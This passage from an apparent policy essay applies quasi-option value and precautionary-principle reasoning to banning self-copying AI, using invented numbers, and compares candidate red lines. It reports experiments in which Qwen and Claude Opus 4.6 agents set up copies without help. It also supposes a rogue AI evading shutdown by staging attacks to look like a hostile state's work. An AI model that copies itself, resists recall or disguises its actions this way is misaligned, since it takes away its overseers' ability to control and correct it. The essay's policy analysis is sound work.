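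Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down particular robots, vehicles and industrial systems, and they wanted to know more about the side effects of emergency measures. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, so the exercises are only a rough guide to how a real government would behave. Real officials might be more cautious, because voters would blame them for damage from a false alarm.

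### Whether an attack would bring governments together

Governments might act much faster after a visible attack. In the exercises, participants who were unsure whether more attacks were coming leaned towards aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. The prospect of a rogue AI also made them want to cooperate with China, which they would otherwise have treated as a rival. Barnett similarly argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the same limits on others. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

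Vermeer expects that governments that had planned together could respond quickly in their own regions, with less damage than any of his worldwide options would cause. Local police could order a hosting company to erase a server that a foreign government could reach only by force. For copies in known data centres, such a recall might do far less harm than it prevented.

The governments would need to make these plans before the attack, and they may not. In early 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts about ways to prevent AI catastrophes. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the experts had little optimism about most of the legal and policy measures, and concludes that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts responded more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so their answers may now be too pessimistic.

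Participants in the exercises also got confirmation within a week that AI agents were responsible, which real officials might not get. An AI trying to survive could avoid killing anyone, or make its attacks look like the work of a hostile state. Copies that committed only small frauds might never alarm governments enough to make them cooperate.

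## Quasi-option value: when irreversibility justifies waiting

Nobody yet knows how much harm self-copying AI systems would do, or whether governments could recall them. A government could therefore forbid self-copying for a few years and decide whether to allow it once researchers know more. In the meantime, people would go without any benefits of self-copying, such as services that restore themselves after a failure. Economists have a theory of when such a delay is worthwhile. Its central idea is quasi-option value, the value of what people can learn by postponing an irreversible choice.

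The theory began with decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average is too willing to build, because the average leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

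Neither result implies that every irreversible choice should be avoided. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the action's net benefit, which may still be large enough to justify it.

### The two-period formula

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the theory. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, develop it later, or leave it wild. Development is permanent. The planner knows what each choice would yield in the first period but not in the second, and will find out before the second period begins.

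B₁(1) and B₁(0) are the first-period net benefits of developing the land and of preserving it. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period net benefits of developed land and of wild land, where θ stands for whatever the planner does not yet know. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The planner compares three values:

- Developing now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
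- Preserving now and choosing later without having learned anything: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Preserving now and choosing later with knowledge of θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of preserving:

QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first term is the average result of making the best choice in each case, and the second is the result of making the single choice that is best on average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows θ can always make the choice that an uninformed planner would make. It can be positive even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about averages.

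### An example with self-copying

Suppose that allowing self-copying now would yield a benefit of 10 (say, in billions of dollars) in the first period. In the second period, it would yield another 20 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 200 with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Suppose also, for now, that nobody could recall the copies.

| Choice | If copies prove harmless (0.9) | If copies prove harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
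|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − 200 = −190 | 8 |
| Ban forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 20 | 0 | 18 |

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour allowing self-copying over banning it, by 8 to 0. But waiting is worth 18, because the government gives up the early benefit of 10 and avoids the loss of 200. A government that expected to learn nothing would keep the ban and get 0, because the average second-period result of allowing self-copying is −2. Quasi-option value is therefore 18 − 0 = 18.

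In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. A planner who has ignored the chance to learn can still reach the right decision by subtracting this tax from the value of going ahead. Here that gives 8 − 18 = −10, which is worse than the ban's 0, so the government should not allow self-copying yet. It shouldn't also add 18 to the table's value of waiting, because that value already includes the benefit of learning.

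Some writers would put the quasi-option value in this example at 10. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, or 18 − 8. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, helped clear up the confusion by distinguishing quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Information is worth 18 to a government that has already decided to wait, and 10 to one that would otherwise have allowed self-copying. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value that economists use for business investments. All of these definitions lead to the same choice.

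Waiting also beats a permanent ban, and would do so with other numbers too. As the OECD points out, a planner who waits can still choose permanent preservation later, so waiting is at least as good, and it is better if development might turn out to be worthwhile. The theory therefore supports a moratorium on self-copying that governments review as evidence comes in, rather than a permanent ban. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a study of greenhouse gases, similarly suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

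A moratorium is better than a permanent ban only if officials act on what they learn. If they would lift it regardless of the evidence, waiting would be worth −2, and the permanent ban would be better. Someone who expects AI companies to get any temporary ban lifted could reasonably prefer a permanent one.

### How large the value can be

Quasi-option value is sometimes too small to change a decision. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example involving a wild relative of maize found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary maize, the plant grows back every year, so breeders might use it to create a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit, and a 90% chance that developing the land would pay.

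The expected future benefit was about $3.1 billion a year from development and $0.8 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value was $328 million, so the planner should preserve the land for now unless developing it immediately would bring at least $328 million more in current benefits than preserving it.

The OECD reviews the few attempts to measure quasi-option value in practice. A study of tropical forest in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found that the chance to learn for another year before committing was worth more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. These studies are too few, and their results too different, to be a useful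 guide to the size of the value for AI.

### Adding the chance of recall

So far the example has assumed that the harm from self-copying is permanent. Now suppose the government tries to recall the copies if they prove harmful. Let q be the probability that the recall works. If it works, the total loss is 20 rather than 200. The 20 includes the cost of the recall and any damage done before it finishes.

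A successful recall saves 180, and the government needs one only in the harmful case, which has a probability of 0.1. The chance of recall therefore adds 0.1 × 180 × q = 18q to the value of allowing self-copying now, which becomes 8 + 18q. Waiting is still worth 18, because a government that learns that copies are harmful never allows them and has nothing to recall. Allowing self-copying now is better if:

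8 + 18q > 18, so q > 10/18, or about 0.56

A government that was sure it could recall the copies should allow self-copying immediately, for an expected value of 26. One that thought recall had a 30% chance of working should wait, since allowing self-copying now would be worth only 13.4. The recommendations differ only because the governments disagree about recall, as both assume the same benefits, size of loss and probability that copies are harmful.

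The break-even point depends on the other numbers too. Let a be the early benefit, h the probability that copies are harmful, L the loss without a recall and r the loss with a successful one. Allowing self-copying now beats waiting if:

q > (L − a/h) / (L − r)

The later benefit of 20 doesn't appear because, if the copies are harmless, the government gets it either way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

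| Assumption changed | Chance of recall needed to justify allowing self-copying now |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| The early benefit is 15 instead of 10 | 0.28 |
| Copies have a 20% chance of being harmful instead of 10% | 0.83 |
| A successful recall still leaves a loss of 80 instead of 20 | 0.83 |
| The loss without a recall is 2,000 instead of 200 | 0.96 |

Copies can also do damage before the government recalls them. If that damage exceeded 100 units, waiting would be better even if the recall were certain to work.

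Past botnet takedowns give no direct estimate of q for AI copies. q may be above the break-even point for a model that needs a large server and below it for one that runs on household devices. The harm each could do also differs, so a government would need a separate calculation for each.

Uncertainty about recall is a reason to do research. Suppose experts think that q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. The average is 0.55, so allowing self-copying now (17.9) and waiting (18) have almost the same expected value. If the government could first find out which figure was right, it would allow self-copying if q were 0.9, for an expected value of 24.2, and wait if q were 0.2, for 18. The average is 21.1, so learning q first is worth up to 3.1 units. An experiment in which defenders try to remove copies from an isolated network could narrow the uncertainty about q without releasing any copies.

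Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that even a small chance of being unable to adjust an investment later affects how much people should invest at first. They should invest less if they may be unable to cut back, but more if they may be unable to expand. In the self-copying example, a small chance that recall would fail does not change the decision, because the government can only allow self-copying or forbid it. If it could choose how many copies to allow, even a small chance might justify starting with fewer.

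### If waiting teaches little

Delay has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything during it. In the original example, if copies cannot be recalled and nothing is learned, the government gets 0 from waiting and 8 from allowing self-copying. If the truth might come out during the delay, waiting is worth 18 times the probability that it does, so waiting is better only if that probability is above 44%. Under a moratorium without a research programme, the probability could easily be lower.

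When researchers are less likely to learn the answer by waiting, a lower chance of recall is also enough to justify going ahead. If they have a 70% chance of finding the answer during the delay, the break-even value of q falls from 0.56 to about 0.32. People who favour waiting therefore need to say what they expect to learn and by when, as well as why recall might fail.

The evidence also has to be reliable. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases as harmful. Without recall, the test would have to catch at least 59% of harmful cases for waiting to be better than allowing self-copying now. That might be difficult, because a laboratory that tested only small groups of agents could miss a population that grows only above a critical size, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

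### If people can learn only by acting

The original theory assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. The economist A. Myrick Freeman objected that people sometimes learn only by developing it, and Miller and Lad made the same point. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. Having to act in order to learn strengthens the case for some development.

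Fisher and Hanemann accept this but think it seldom applies to environmental harm. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. They add that even if people have to act to learn, the best policy depends on how much they have to do. If one small well provides nearly all the information, there is no reason to develop the whole field.

Researchers can likewise learn a lot about self-copying on isolated networks, but some questions about recalling copies might remain open until copies had spread on the internet.

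A small trial on the open internet would be much riskier than an exploratory well, because one escaped copy could start a large population, whereas a well stays the size its owners made it. Let x be the chance that copies, if harmful, escape from the trial and spread. If the trial has no other downside and reveals the truth, it is worth 18 − 20x when copies cannot be recalled. This is better than allowing self-copying outright if x is below one half, but always worse than learning the same thing in isolation. A government should therefore learn what it can from isolated experiments before it considers an open trial.

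### If the delay is itself irreversible

Waiting can also close off options. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments might delay controls to avoid wasting money on them, while greenhouse gases continue to build up. This leaves two irreversible losses to compare, the money and the warming. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, makes the more general point that people who put off a good action often lose some of its benefits and may miss their only chance to take it.

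A moratorium on self-copying might fail in this way if some people ignored it. If x is now the chance that somebody spreads harmful copies during the delay, waiting is again worth 18 − 20x. When x is above one half, the government would do better to allow self-copying and at least collect the early benefit. But this is a weak argument for abandoning a moratorium, because allowing self-copying might make such a spread more likely or harder to notice. A better response would be to reduce x by guarding private weights and securing the machines that copies would use.

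Delaying chip controls also makes later recall harder, because chips sold without controls stay in use for years. A government can therefore have good reason to start work on some controls immediately, even while it waits to allow self-copying.

But controls can be irreversible as well. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined both kinds of irreversibility for pollution that accumulates. People who expect to learn more may want to pollute less now, because they cannot take the pollution back. They may also want to spend less on pollution controls now, because they cannot recover the money if the controls turn out to be unnecessary. Expecting to learn more can therefore favour more or less caution, depending on which effect is larger.

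The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring every chip maker to build in a licensing system that later proved useless. A moratorium is much easier to undo, since a government can lift it by changing the law. Quasi-option value is therefore a better argument for a temporary ban on self-copying than for requiring expensive, untested hardware.

### When more learning favours less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how people should change their first decision if they expect better information later. For an all-or-nothing choice that fixes everything afterwards, the result is consistent with Arrow and Fisher. If a planner who expects little information should keep the option open, so should one who expects more. Epstein also found that a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highways should build fewer at first when expecting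 better information.

The result changes when Epstein considers someone who spreads their wealth over three periods. Because spending is irreversible, the prospect of learning more about future investment returns is a reason to save. But better information will also help the saver invest more wisely, leaving them better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they grow richer. The saver should save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Epstein also found that a firm that must order equipment before hiring workers might order more or less when it expects better information about prices.

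*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this reasoning to a product that may be toxic. People consume it in two periods, and the harm in the second depends on how much has accumulated from both. Between the periods, scientists learn more about its toxicity. The prospect of better science has two opposite effects on early consumption. People will be able to use the product more efficiently later, so they can worry less about consuming it now. But their later exposure will also vary more with what the scientists find, which is a reason to be careful now.

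Gollier and colleagues showed that the second effect is larger only if people are prudent enough. If v(c) is the value that people get from consuming an amount c, their risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and their prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Prudence measures how strongly people save to protect themselves against future risks. Better science to come justifies less consumption now only if:

P ≥ 2A

For people with constant relative risk aversion, the prospect of better science should lead to more care only if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is no higher than 1. Estimates of this coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, so the data do not show whether that prospect should make people more careful or less.

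In one of their simulations, with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of better information reduced early consumption from 10 units to 4. When people also couldn't remove any of the accumulated product later, early consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of better information increased early consumption if people could remove the product later. If they couldn't, it could either increase or reduce early consumption.

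These results compare people who face the same risk but expect to learn different amounts about it. They show that the prospect of learning does not always justify extra caution. A large enough expected loss can still justify caution, even if nobody will ever learn more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that learning favours flexibility in more situations than economists had recognised, but finds that this fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

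How much these exceptions matter for self-copying depends on whether the first spread is irreversible. If a few escaped copies would inevitably grow into a population that nobody could remove, the choice is close to all-or-nothing, and Epstein's result supports waiting. If governments could keep the number of copies low and the harm depended on how many were running, they would be choosing an amount, as in Gollier and colleagues' model. They might then reasonably allow a few copies under supervision while they learned more. People who think suppression would work therefore have less reason to see the prospect of learning as an argument for a complete ban.

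*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) uses option theory to defend a version of the precautionary principle, under which regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. How much they should pay depends on the size of the harm, what they expect to learn and the chance that they could reverse it.

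## Precaution and where to draw a fixed line

The chance to learn more can justify banning self-copying for a few years, but it cannot justify keeping the ban whatever researchers find. Some people want that stronger rule, a bright line, meaning a fixed prohibition that applies without weighing costs and benefits in each case. To defend it, they need another premise. They might argue that the possible harm is so bad that no benefit could justify risking it, or that officials will make worse decisions by weighing each case than by following a rule.

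### Weak and strong precaution

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against serious threats before scientists have proved them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The roughly 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further and wanted the people proposing a risky activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof.

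If a government extended the Rio version to AI, it could restrict self-copying before any copies had spread out of control, but it would still have to show that the restriction was worth its cost. Under the Wingspread version, a company that wanted to run a self-copying system might have to prove that it could recall the copies. Neither version is an absolute ban, because the company might be able to prove this.

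Sunstein's best-known objection is to a much stronger version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates risks too, so this version forbids both regulating and not regulating. For example, a ban on self-copying might prevent security companies from building agents that spread through a customer's network to repair its machines, which could leave more machines open to criminals.

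Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone proposes such a principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms from acting and from not acting are seldom equal. This is a good answer for self-copying, since a repair agent could ask a person before each copy and still do most of its work. But officials who give this answer are comparing the risks on both sides, which a bright line was supposed to make unnecessary.

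Sunstein accepts narrower forms of precaution, in which governments pay to keep options open and take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. These are reasons to worry about catastrophes whether or not they are permanent. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. The word is more useful if it means a loss of flexibility or the loss of something unique. A lingering population of copies that sends spam would reduce people's flexibility somewhat, but it would not destroy anything irreplaceable.

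### Choosing by the worst case

Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Officials can use it without knowing any probabilities. In the earlier example of a government deciding about self-copying, maximin rules out allowing it immediately, but it does not favour a permanent ban over waiting, because the worst result of either is zero. A related rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. It favours waiting, which would sacrifice at most 10 units, over a permanent ban, which could sacrifice 30.

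Maximin can also give absurd advice. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
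- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A ban on copying without human approval meets the condition about gains fairly well, because developers could get most of the benefits by having a person approve each copy, but a ban on training more capable models does not, because it might mean giving up new medicines and scientific discoveries. Whether the condition about unacceptable outcomes is met depends on the model. Copies of a small model on television boxes could be a costly nuisance without being a catastrophe. Gardiner's version of maximin therefore supports a narrow rule about dangerous systems that copy themselves without approval more than it supports a broad rule about AI.

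### Ruin and repeated risks

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, argue more directly for strict rules. Their concern is ruin, a loss from which a whole system can never recover, such as human extinction. They argue that people should not weigh costs and benefits when an action could cause ruin, and should not take the action unless they are nearly certain it is safe.

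One of their reasons is that small risks add up. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin each time, the probability of ruin after n times is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% after 100 actions and 63% after 10,000. Officials who approved each action because its risk was tiny would probably approve a disastrous one eventually. The argument applies quite well to AI companies, which run enormous numbers of agents. But it assumes the risk stays the same. If people learned enough from each action to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed two in 10,000, however long they continued.

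Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But a ban might also have a tiny chance of leading to ruin, perhaps by weakening people's defences against some other catastrophe. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and officials could not use the calculation to choose between them.

Philosophers have tried to avoid infinities by ranking options by their chance of catastrophe and using other benefits only to break ties. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson argues that such models face a three-way dilemma that includes paralysis and choice cycles. Paralysis could arise if the smallest difference in risk always decides, because officials could then almost never consider anything else. A cycle could arise if officials ignore differences below one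 in a million. Suppose option B is more useful than A but adds 0.6 in a million to the risk, and C is more useful than B and adds another 0.6. Officials would prefer B to A and C to B, but also A to C, because the difference between A and C is 1.2 in a million, which is too large to ignore.

To avoid paralysis, Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harms that could spread through a whole system. They would let governments weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do mostly local damage. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably. Self-copying AI can clearly spread, but it falls under their principle only if the spread could also be ruinous. They also warn against adding new interventions to prevent ruin, and prefer removing the source of a threat or putting up barriers to its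 spread. This favours keeping self-copying systems off open networks and counts against releasing a second self-copying program to stop them.

In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a reply in *Nature Biotechnology*, Tagliabue (2015) accuses Taleb and colleagues of rewriting the precautionary principle. The version in the Rio Declaration stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse not to act, but does not require near-certainty that something is safe. Tagliabue is right about the wording, but a stricter rule can still be correct.

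Tagliabue's other objection matters more for AI. Genetically modified crops are defined by how they were made rather than by their traits. Breeders have produced two potatoes that lack the same kind of starch, one by inserting genes and the other by inducing mutations, and a ban on genetic modification would cover only the first. Self-copying is also defined by method. If a person uses a script to install a model on a thousand strangers' computers, those copies are as hard to recall as a thousand that the model installed itself. A ban aimed at preventing unrecallable copies should cover both.

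In the reply, Tagliabue accepts the general account of risk for the sake of argument and disputes its application to crops, so the reply does not refute the argument about ruin. Tagliabue says no genetically modified plant can spread uncontrollably across the planet. Nobody can be equally confident that AI can't, because agents have already spread through test networks.

In *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues told another critic that they had not performed a "statistical analysis" of biological evidence. Their case rests on how harm could spread, and they think even many safe trials provide little evidence about a rare disaster. Their position differs from the case for a moratorium because a government that is waiting to learn can lift its ban after good results, whereas one that follows Taleb and colleagues would first need a very long record of safety.

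### Fixed rules against case-by-case judgement

People who reject the argument about infinite harm may still want a fixed rule because they distrust the officials who would judge each case, partly since those officials may not be able to see the danger point. Barnett argues that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it is capable enough to be catastrophic, so people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. With self-copying, the danger point could be the number of copies beyond which recall fails, which depends on copying and removal rates that nobody has measured outside laboratories. A regulator could not say whether three copies or 300 would be safe, and zero is the only limit that is safe on every estimate.

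A limit of zero also forbids harmless uses and some trials that could measure those rates. Governments could allow some of these by exempting isolated networks. But they can't be sure that a fixed line comes before the danger point if nobody can see where that point is. A ban on self-copying might take effect years before a weak model makes it necessary, or after someone has already stolen a model's weights.

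Another reason for a fixed line is that the pressure for exceptions grows as developers approach it. Barnett expects strong incentives to build highly capable models and disagreement about how dangerous they are. A company that has nearly finished such a model has already spent most of the money, and it can warn that a rival will finish first. If ten companies each ask for a dangerous exception and a regulator has a 90% chance of refusing each one, the chance that it refuses all ten is about 35%. If the law allows no exceptions, the regulator has nothing to negotiate.

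Companies can still lobby legislators to repeal a fixed rule, or argue that what they are doing doesn't count as self-copying. They will find this easier if the rule also forbids obviously harmless things. A narrower rule with a few exceptions may therefore last longer than a broad one with none.

Simple rules are also easier to check. Investigators can more easily establish whether an agent started a copy on an unapproved machine than whether the expected benefits justified it. This matters most between rival governments, each of which wants evidence that the other is complying. Barnett's plan for restraining AI therefore limits how much computation a training run can use, which inspectors could verify by monitoring large data centres.

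But training computation, though easy to measure, may stop being a good guide to danger. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, developers could stay under an unchanged limit while training models that would once have needed 9 to 3,600 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each change would restart the argument that a fixed rule was meant to settle.

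### How existing red lines treat self-copying

The best-known red line on self-copying comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This red line also covers an AI system creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

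The clause could be about what systems can do or what people let them do. If it is about ability, the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment are already over the line. Many ordinary programming models may be too, because they install software on other machines as part of their normal work. If it is about permission, the experiment is harder to classify, because the researchers approved the copying but deliberately gave no help during it.

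In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a Qwen model, which was not a copy of itself and probably not similar in ability. Air and colleagues also report that some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. A rule against an AI system transferring its own weights would cover neither case. A better rule would cover any new agent that an AI system starts on a machine where nobody has authorised that agent to run, whichever model it uses and wherever its weights come from.

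AI companies have treated replication as a warning sign rather than prohibiting it absolutely, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their policies on it. According to Air and colleagues, by May 2026 replication no longer triggered ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and no longer held up a release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The companies relaxed these rules while their models were getting much better at the component skills, which is some evidence that developers loosen their limits as they approach them. But the companies may also have had good reasons. Replication does little harm unless a system can also survive and do damage, and METR independently gave the threat a lower priority. We can't tell from the history which explanation is right. Either way, a company can rewrite its own threshold, so people who want a fixed line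 need someone outside the company to enforce it.

### Where irreversibility would put the line

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last five include training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing autonomous models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build another model that could, or if people could modify it to do either.

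In Barnett's scheme, training can lead directly to the release of either sort of model. If governments want to stop before the first irreversible step, they should therefore draw the line at training, long before an AI system copies itself.

These ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. They concern whether governments could still restrain AI development, not whether people could stop a particular population of copies. Barnett also notes that some systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, so releasing an autonomous model is not always a catastrophe.

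The other two developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse are continued progress in training methods and new approaches to AI, including running models for longer to get better results. Someone who wanted to stop before every irreversible step would therefore have to restrict research as well as training. Barnett does think a long pause would require some restrictions on research. Anyone unwilling to go that far can't use irreversibility to justify drawing the line later, because all five developments have the same rating. They would have to justify it by how much harm each step could do and how much people would lose by forbidding it.

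The table compares four places where governments could draw a line.

| Line | What it would forbid | How people could check | Main cost | Recall after someone crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training a system that can copy itself | Tests of models and monitoring of large training runs | Losing many useful programming models | Deletion is possible while the weights are private, but hard to prove |
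| Release of weights | Publishing a model that could do severe harm | Watching public hubs | Less open research and competition | Nobody can expect to erase every stored copy |
| Permission | Letting a system set up copies without a person's approval | Audits of developers' settings and records | Slower work while people approve copies | Fairly easy if all the copies are on known machines |
| First unauthorised copy | Any copy on a machine where nobody authorised it to run | Detecting the copy | Very little for lawful users | Possible if defenders find it before it spreads |

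Drawing the line at the capability to self-copy leaves the most room for error, but this line is the hardest to define. The skills that let an agent copy itself also let it maintain a company's servers. Governments would have to forbid much of what customers pay for, or find a test that separates self-copying from ordinary work. It is also too late to draw this line for models as capable as Qwen3.6-27B, because their weights are already public.

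The first unauthorised copy is a clearer event, but it is not usually the point of no return. In the earlier growth example, a single copy's descendants died out two times in three, even with nobody looking for them. The first copy should therefore trigger an emergency response, with the developer immediately warning hosting companies and other governments. That response comes too late to be the main form of prevention, and it works only if somebody notices the copy.

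Recall becomes much harder once a developer publishes a model's weights, but a ban on every release would also cover models too weak to do serious harm. A more reasonable rule would require developers to test a model for severe dangers before publishing it, and forbid publication if the model fails. This rule still depends on a judgement about harm, so officials would have to resist pressure in individual cases.

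A rule that a person must approve each copy is much better suited to having no exceptions, because a developer with a good reason to make a copy can get approval. Governments could require that approval today without deciding how dangerous self-copying is or waiting for better tests. Criminals would approve their own copies, so the rule would also need to forbid putting copies on other people's machines without their consent. Many countries' computer crime laws already forbid that.
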